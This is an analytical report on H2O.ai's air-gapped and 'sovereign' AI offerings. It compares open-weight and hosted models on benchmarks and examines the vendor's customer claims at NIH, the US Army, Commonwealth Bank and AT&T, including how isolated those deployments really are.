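All these agents could search the internet, which matters at least as much as the choice of model. An air-gapped agent could not answer the GAIA question about the acne trial unless somebody had already copied the relevant page onto its network. Many GAIA questions require the agent to visit a website, so even R1's 45 per cent is almost certainly higher than an air-gapped system would score.

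Chai and colleagues measured the effect on 61 past FutureX questions. They first asked six models to answer from memory. Then they gave the models a search tool and a page reader, with a filter to remove anything that had appeared after the prediction date or gave away the answer. Each figure is the average of three runs, using the FutureX formula:

| Model | Open weights? | From memory | With web tools |
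|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Yes | 10.4 | 35.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | No | 9.4 | 33.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | No | 15.1 | 33.1 |
| GLM-5 | Yes | 11.8 | 30.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Yes | 12.1 | 27.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 9.8 | 22.8 |

With web tools, the three open-weight models averaged 31.0 and the three hosted models averaged 29.7. Answering from memory, both groups averaged 11.4. Web access raised every model's score by 13 to 25 points, while open weights made no visible difference. The sample is small, but the effect of web access is large and consistent enough that it is unlikely to be chance.

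Forecasting is unusually hard for an isolated system because it depends on fresh news. A system that answers questions about an agency's own procurement rules, as the NIH's h2oGPTe assistant does, needs the agency's documents much more than the web. A site that needs news can also import it. *FutureSim* (2026), another forecasting test, gives agents a local store of articles up to a simulated date and disables web search. Open-weight models became significantly more accurate on this test when the researchers improved the agent software around them. An intelligence agency could do something similar with a daily delivery of articles, although someone would have to select and transfer them.

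A fair test of the air-gapped product would run h2oGPTe with an open-weight model, no web connection and a fixed collection of documents. H2O.ai could easily publish such a result, and customers with isolated networks would learn more from it than from any first-place ranking on GAIA or FutureX.

### How far behind are open-weight models now?

Open-weight models trail hosted models by months, and the size of the gap depends on the test. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took each open-weight model's score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and looked up when a hosted model had first matched it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best hosted model at the time, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

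Other measurements are less favorable to open-weight models. Epoch AI found that they lagged the frontier by an average of four months between January and May 2026, equal to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its later studies, listed in *Open-weight models*, put the lag at about seven months for visual reasoning about furniture assembly and six to seven months for cybersecurity. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated a lag of four to seven months for cybersecurity, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

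A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models?*, compared 17 benchmarks and found that open models lag by four to six months on those with public questions and by eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions. An organisation's own documents are more like a private test, so the longer estimate may be a better guide for buyers.

The gap also changes with each release. In October, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's separate Intelligence Index, 3 points behind Claude Opus 5.5 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI then released new models in November, and by 4 December Kimi was 11 to 12 points behind the leaders (EconoTimes, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*, 2026).

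Hosted models score far higher than open-weight models on a few tests. One is ARC-AGI-3, which asks agents to work out the rules of unfamiliar games. ARC Prize's *Results* put GPT-6.2 at 100 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7 per cent, compared with 5.8 per cent for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 0.4 per cent for Meta's Muse Spark Open. Neither DeepSeek's model nor Meta's is the strongest open-weight model, but the difference suggests that an isolated agent may do much worse on tasks unlike anything in its training.

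An air-gapped site also falls further behind every day until somebody brings in a new model:

lag at the site = lag when the model came out + time since then

Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind hosted models when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November. If hosted models kept improving at the same rate, a site that installed it that day and kept it for a year would then be 429 days (about 14 months) behind. For isolated customers, the routine for replacing models may matter more than which model they start with.

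The leading open-weight models are Chinese, which is a further problem for some government buyers. Even with an air gap, a ministry may distrust how a foreign company trained a model, or have rules against using it. The strongest American alternative in Raschka's comparison is Amazon Ergo, whose weights came out on 1 December. Two days later, it was 177 days behind the hosted frontier, so avoiding Chinese models currently adds about three months to the lag. Ergo has about a trillion parameters and needs more than a dozen 80 GB GPUs even at one byte per parameter. Google's Gemma 4 31B, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and NVIDIA's Nemotron models are smaller American options that are easier to run but further behind. For example, gpt-oss-120b, from August 2025, scores 140.8 on Epoch AI's index, slightly below Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

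### H2O.ai's own small models

H2O.ai also trains its own models, though they are much too small to replace Claude in the Super Agent. Its AWS marketplace listing describes two open-weight families for use on devices and offline. Danube models work with text, and H2OVL Mississippi models read images of documents and come in sizes of 0.8 and 2 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the larger Mississippi model needs 4 GB for its weights, so it can run on an ordinary laptop.

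A small model can be good enough when the task is narrow and the answers are easy to check. Mississippi can copy the date and total from a scanned invoice, and a simple program can check whether the items add up. A text model can sort incoming letters into ten categories, especially after fine-tuning on a few thousand letters that staff have already sorted. A small model costs little to run on every document, and it can leave the difficult ones to a larger model or a person. It is less suited to planning a long investigation, because the agent has to choose among many possible steps and one early mistake can spoil everything after it.

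In March 2026 H2O.ai announced that the Mississippi models had passed a million downloads a month, and took this as a sign that sovereign AI had become mainstream. Download counts don't measure accuracy. They also don't measure how many organisations use the models, since one automated system can fetch the same files thousands of times. In the same announcement, H2O.ai claimed that Mississippi matched models from Qwen, DeepSeek and Google in public benchmarks, but gave no scores. A hospital choosing a model to read its admission forms would learn more by running two or three candidates on a few hundred old forms and counting the mistakes.

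## Who uses it, and how isolated are those deployments?

The clearest public example of h2oGPTe on an isolated network is at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where a chatbot answers staff questions about internal rules. Commonwealth Bank of Australia and AT&T, two of H2O.ai's best-known commercial customers, have had much bigger results, but H2O.ai does not claim that either runs the software on an air-gapped network. The US Army has bought licences, but its public notice has little detail about how it uses them.

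| Customer | What it runs | Where | Reported result | Who reports the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | h2oGPTe chatbot for policy and procurement questions | Oracle isolated cloud linked to the NIH intranet | 8,000 users, about 10,000 requests avoided a year | H2O.ai |
| US Army Criminal Investigation Division | Licences for generative and predictive tools | Hybrid cloud on the division's network | None published | – |
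| Commonwealth Bank | Predictive and generative AI, including real-time customer scoring | Not stated, but the bank operates it | Scam losses down 76%, fraud down 30% or 70% | H2O.ai |
| AT&T | A fine-tuned model, and h2oGPTe for call centres | Not stated | 91% accuracy at 35% of the prior cost | H2O.ai |

### The NIH assistant

NIH keeps its rules on finance, procurement, travel and budgets in hundreds of documents on SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing system. Staff struggled to find what they needed and repeatedly sent support teams the same questions. According to H2O.ai's case study, *NIH cuts IT ticket volume with secure, air-gapped generative AI*, an AI assistant now answers those questions from the documents and links to its sources. It serves 8,000 employees and saves the support teams roughly 10,000 requests a year. H2O.ai does not name the language model or publish any measure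 of how often the answers are right.

The company also does not explain how it arrived at 10,000. Nobody can count requests that staff never made, so the figure presumably comes from comparing the number of requests before and after, or from assuming that a certain share of chatbot answers replaced a request. A before-and-after comparison would be hard to interpret because NIH's workforce also shrank, and fewer staff send fewer requests. Federal News Network's *NIH expands AI pilots amid staffing reductions* (2026) reported that the workforce fell by more than 4,000 in just over a year, to about 17,000 in early 2026. The 8,000 employees would be nearly half of that workforce, though some of them may have access to the chatbot without using it.

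Even if the reported figure is accurate, the saving is modest. Ten thousand requests a year is about 40 per working day. If each one takes a support worker 15 minutes, the assistant saves 2,500 hours a year, or one to two full-time jobs. H2O.ai's case study doesn't say what NIH pays, so readers can't compare the saving with the cost. Staff also get answers sooner, which may be worth more than the support time.

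The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, describes an earlier stage of the project in its public inventory of AI systems. One entry, HHS's *NBS Virtual Assistant*, covers a chatbot for users of the NIH Business System, the agency's financial system. HHS does not name the vendor, but this is probably the H2O.ai assistant, because the director H2O.ai quotes runs the office responsible for that system. The project started in January 2024, and buying or development began that July. HHS put it at the "Implementation and Assessment" stage, with no implementation date. In the same inventory, HHS (2024) listed two other NIH tools, NHLBI Chat and the NIAID GenAI Toolkit, as already in operation.

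H2O.ai's case study has no date, so NIH may have since moved the assistant into full service. The document collection may have grown too. HHS mentioned guides to invoicing between agencies, user accounts and an administrative system called PRISM, while H2O.ai's description also includes travel and budgets.

### How isolated is it?

H2O.ai describes the NIH assistant as fully air-gapped. It runs in an Oracle Cloud Isolated Region, which connects to the NIH intranet but not to the public internet. Oracle sells these regions as complete copies of its cloud that customers can put in their own data centres, with as few as three racks of equipment. The regions have no internet connection, but Oracle advertises them as "directly connected to government networks".

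NIH's assistant is connected to the agency's intranet, so it is not behind a strict air gap, which data cross only when a person moves them. *Definition of "Air Gapped"* (Josefowitz, 2022) quotes such a definition from a discussion of network security rules. At NIH, an employee types a question on an ordinary work computer, the intranet carries it to the assistant, and the answer comes back within seconds. Staff can also join the network from home through a VPN, an encrypted connection over the internet.

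The arrangement still protects NIH's documents, because the assistant cannot send them to OpenAI or Anthropic and an outsider cannot reach it directly. But the employee's computer can reach both the assistant and the internet, so an attacker who took over that computer could question the assistant and send the answers out. A strict air gap would make this much harder. "Private network without internet access" describes this setup more accurately than "air-gapped".

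SharePoint may be a second connection. Links in the National Cancer Institute's *Generative AI Resources Available to NIH Researchers* suggest that some of NIH's SharePoint sites are on Microsoft's hosted service. If the assistant fetches its documents from those sites automatically, it depends on an outside cloud service, and H2O.ai's claim of "no external SaaS" (software that another company hosts) is wrong. NIH could avoid this by keeping the documents on an internal server or by exporting them and loading the copies by hand. H2O.ai reports only that the assistant takes in documents from SharePoint.

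Government records neither confirm nor contradict the Oracle part of the account. HHS planned to cover the assistant under the security authorisation for NIH Business System Cloud. According to HHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2025), that system's hardware is in a secured NIH data centre, separated from public networks, and staff must log in with a government identity card through the VPN. The system also shares data with the Treasury, the General Services Administration and Citibank. The assessment doesn't mention the assistant or an isolated region, though an Oracle region could be in the same data centre.

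An isolated region would be a surprisingly large installation for a chatbot that explains invoices. Oracle (2026) describes the product as a cloud for classified defence and intelligence work, and says it takes about a year to build and needs around 50 customer or partner staff at first. NIH probably didn't build one for this chatbot alone. The chatbot may share a region with other systems, or H2O.ai may be using Oracle's product name loosely for a different government cloud.

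NIH also lets its staff use hosted models. In May 2026 the National Cancer Institute's guide listed Gemini, Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot as free for NIH scientists. The guide barred health records, sensitive personal information and trade secrets from ChatGPT. It had looser rules for Gemini, allowing grant data and "procurement sensitive" data, and it allowed many types of data on Claude, though nothing classified. NIH also has its own chatbot for researchers, which accepts unpublished work and clinical data with the patients' identities removed. According to NIH's *ChIRP*, the agency built it with OpenAI's GPT-4o in Microsoft's cloud.

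So NIH allows a hosted model to handle procurement data, one of the subjects it uses the isolated assistant for. Its rules may have been stricter when it started the project in 2024, and it has good reason to protect the Social Security numbers and bank details in the financial system next to the assistant. But HHS recorded that the assistant itself involves no personal information. The deployment is good evidence that h2oGPTe can answer questions for a large agency on a private network, but it doesn't show that the agency needed an isolated system for the job.

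### The US Army's licences

An Army contracting office at Picatinny Arsenal in New Jersey bought H2O.ai software licences on 25 September 2025 for the Army Criminal Investigation Division in Quantico, Virginia. The order (W15QKN-25-F-0477) covered three months, with an option for nine more that would have ended on 25 September 2026. SAM Daily's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Platform* (2025) reproduces the official notice. The Army published the notice on 5 December, before the first three months ended, so it does not show whether the division took up the option.

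The order has a fixed price, but the notice omits the amount, and no figure appears to be public. The Army bought the licences through an existing software contract under which several sellers normally compete for each order. It avoided this competition through an exception in federal purchasing rules for goods so unusual or specialised that only one seller can provide them at the quality required. An Army official therefore argued in writing that the division needed H2O.ai's product in particular, though this doesn't show that the Army had tested the product against its rivals.

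*Artificial Intelligence (AI) Platform*, a summary of the order on the contract-tracking site HigherGov, says the division hoped investigators would use the software to look for patterns in law-enforcement data, predict crime trends and analyse digital evidence. The purchase included H2O.ai's generative platform and Driverless AI, an older product that builds predictive models automatically. Predicting crime trends is a typical job for Driverless AI, so language models may account for only part of the intended use.

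HigherGov lists support for air-gapped installation among the product's features, along with Impact Level 5, a Defense Department security standard for sensitive but unclassified data. But according to the same summary, the division would run the software in "hybrid cloud environments" on its own network. A hybrid cloud combines an organisation's own machines with a cloud company's, so this is probably not an air-gapped system. The record contains no evidence of classified use, or that investigators had started using the software.

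H2O.ai also has a presence in the intelligence market, though the public evidence for it is thinner. The company announced in *H2O.ai Listed in AWS “ICMP” for the US Federal Government* that its software was in Amazon's online catalogue for US intelligence agencies. Ordering from the catalogue is easier for an agency than negotiating a new contract, but H2O.ai did not name any agency that had ordered its software.

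### FedRAMP High

On 20 May 2026, H2O.ai announced that its Cloud for Government had achieved FedRAMP High, which the company now calls a certification. FedRAMP's official list confirms that the service is "FedRAMP Certified" but does not show the level. The level comes from H2O.ai, which repeats it in *FedRAMP High Changes the Standard for Federal AI*.

Under FedRAMP, an assessor checks how a cloud provider controls access, encrypts data, keeps logs and responds to break-ins, and other agencies can reuse the results instead of examining the service from scratch. The High level is meant for unclassified data whose loss or exposure could do severe harm, such as health or police records. An agency choosing between hosted services can therefore take the certification as solid evidence about H2O.ai's security.

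The certified product is a cloud service that agencies reach over a network, with the provider responsible for many of the controls, so the certification is not evidence about air-gapped operation. An agency that installs h2oGPTe in its own building needs its own security approval, as NIH did for its assistant. NIH and the Army chose H2O.ai before the May announcement, so the certification cannot explain their decisions.

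H2O.ai's marketing blurs the distinction between FedRAMP-certified and air-gapped deployments. *Sovereign AI for the U.S. Federal Government* promises AI that runs "FedRAMP High certified, air-gapped, and explainable", implying that one installation could be all three. FedRAMP approval also barely distinguishes H2O.ai from the hosted models it argues against, since the National Cancer Institute describes both Gemini and Claude as FedRAMP approved.

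### Commonwealth Bank

H2O.ai gives two different figures for how much Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest bank, has reduced fraud. On its home page, *H2O AI Super Agent™ for Sovereign AI*, it claims that the bank "cuts fraud by 70%". In *Sovereign AI is Owning your AI*, it claims a 76 per cent cut in scam losses and a 30 per cent cut in fraud. Neither page gives a starting date or explains what its figures measure.

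Banks usually distinguish between the two crimes. In a scam, a criminal tricks customers into sending money themselves. In fraud, the criminal makes the payment without the customer's permission, for example with a stolen card number. The 70 per cent might be an older figure for scams that H2O.ai labelled as fraud. It might also combine the two. If both of the other figures refer to money lost, and *s* is the share of the original losses that came from scams, then:

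0.76 × s + 0.30 × (1 − s) = 0.70

This gives s = 0.87, so the figures would agree if scams had caused 87 per cent of the losses. That is possible, but H2O.ai doesn't publish the data needed to check it. Until it does, 30 per cent is the safer figure for fraud, because the page it comes from at least separates fraud from scams.

Predictive models probably account for most of the software's contribution. H2O.ai reports that the bank scores more than 16 million customers in real time. This is a job for H2O.ai's older predictive tools, which use details such as the amount, the recipient and the customer's usual habits to estimate the chance that something is wrong. H2O.ai credits "predictive and generative AI" together and doesn't say how much each contributed. Losses also depend on the bank's rules for delaying suspicious payments, warnings to customers, police action against scammers and other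 factors outside the software. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much of the 76 per cent the software caused.

H2O.ai says the bank owns and operates the system but doesn't say whether it runs in the bank's data centre or in a cloud. Either way, it can't be strictly air-gapped, because to stop a payment in real time the model has to receive transactions from the bank's live systems and return a score before the money leaves. The system is therefore sovereign in H2O.ai's sense of ownership, but it isn't evidence of how well an isolated h2oGPTe works.

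Commonwealth Bank is also an investor in H2O.ai, which neither page mentions beside the figures. Wells Fargo is both an investor and a listed customer, and Capital One and New York Life have invested as well. A bank with a stake in its supplier gains if the supplier looks successful, so its praise is weaker evidence than an independent customer's. This applies to the home page's quotation from Andrew McMullan, Commonwealth Bank's former chief data and analytics officer, who said that the bank had trained 900 analysts to use H2O.ai and that its decisions were "100% better". Still, a bank is unlikely to rely on a bad fraud model just to help a small investment, so the investment is more a reason to doubt the size of the benefit than to doubt that the bank uses the software.

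### AT&T

AT&T, the US telephone company, is the better commercial example for language models. H2O.ai reports that a model fine-tuned for AT&T reached 91 per cent accuracy at 35 per cent of the prior cost. But H2O.ai doesn't say what job the model does, what system did it before, or how accurate that system was.

The result could mean different things depending on the old system's accuracy, which is missing. Suppose the new model sorts a million customer calls by topic and, at 91 per cent accuracy, gets 90,000 wrong. If the old system was 95 per cent accurate, it got 50,000 wrong, and AT&T accepted almost twice as many errors in return for the saving. The new model is both cheaper and more accurate if the old system was only 85 per cent accurate. The 91 per cent may also measure agreement with a larger model's answers, in which case the true accuracy could be higher or lower.

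AT&T most likely saved money by replacing a large general model with a smaller one trained for a single task, which would save money in a rented cloud too. H2O.ai doesn't say where AT&T's model runs. It also says that AT&T carries 465 petabytes of traffic a day, but that figure measures traffic on the telephone and data network, not the amount of text the model reads.

H2O.ai's home page also quotes Andy Markus, AT&T's chief data officer, as saying that within a year AT&T had earned back twice what it spent on generative AI. The page attributes this return to AT&T's work with h2oGPTe, but Markus was describing all of AT&T's spending on generative AI, which may include other suppliers' products. AT&T is more than an ordinary customer, since its data teams helped H2O.ai develop the Feature Store, a product for storing and sharing the inputs to predictive models. H2O.ai doesn't name AT&T among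 its investors.

### No documented use in patient care

H2O.ai also markets sovereign AI to healthcare institutions, but it does not appear to have published an example of a hospital using h2oGPTe in patient care, with or without an air gap. NIH is a medical agency, but its assistant handles invoices and travel, and HHS classed the assistant as affecting neither people's rights nor their safety.

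The nearest thing to a clinical project is at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs a large network of hospitals. H2O.ai announced that it had joined a team of small businesses on a contract to improve the department's health services. This lets H2O.ai take part in future projects, but the company didn't describe a system already in use.
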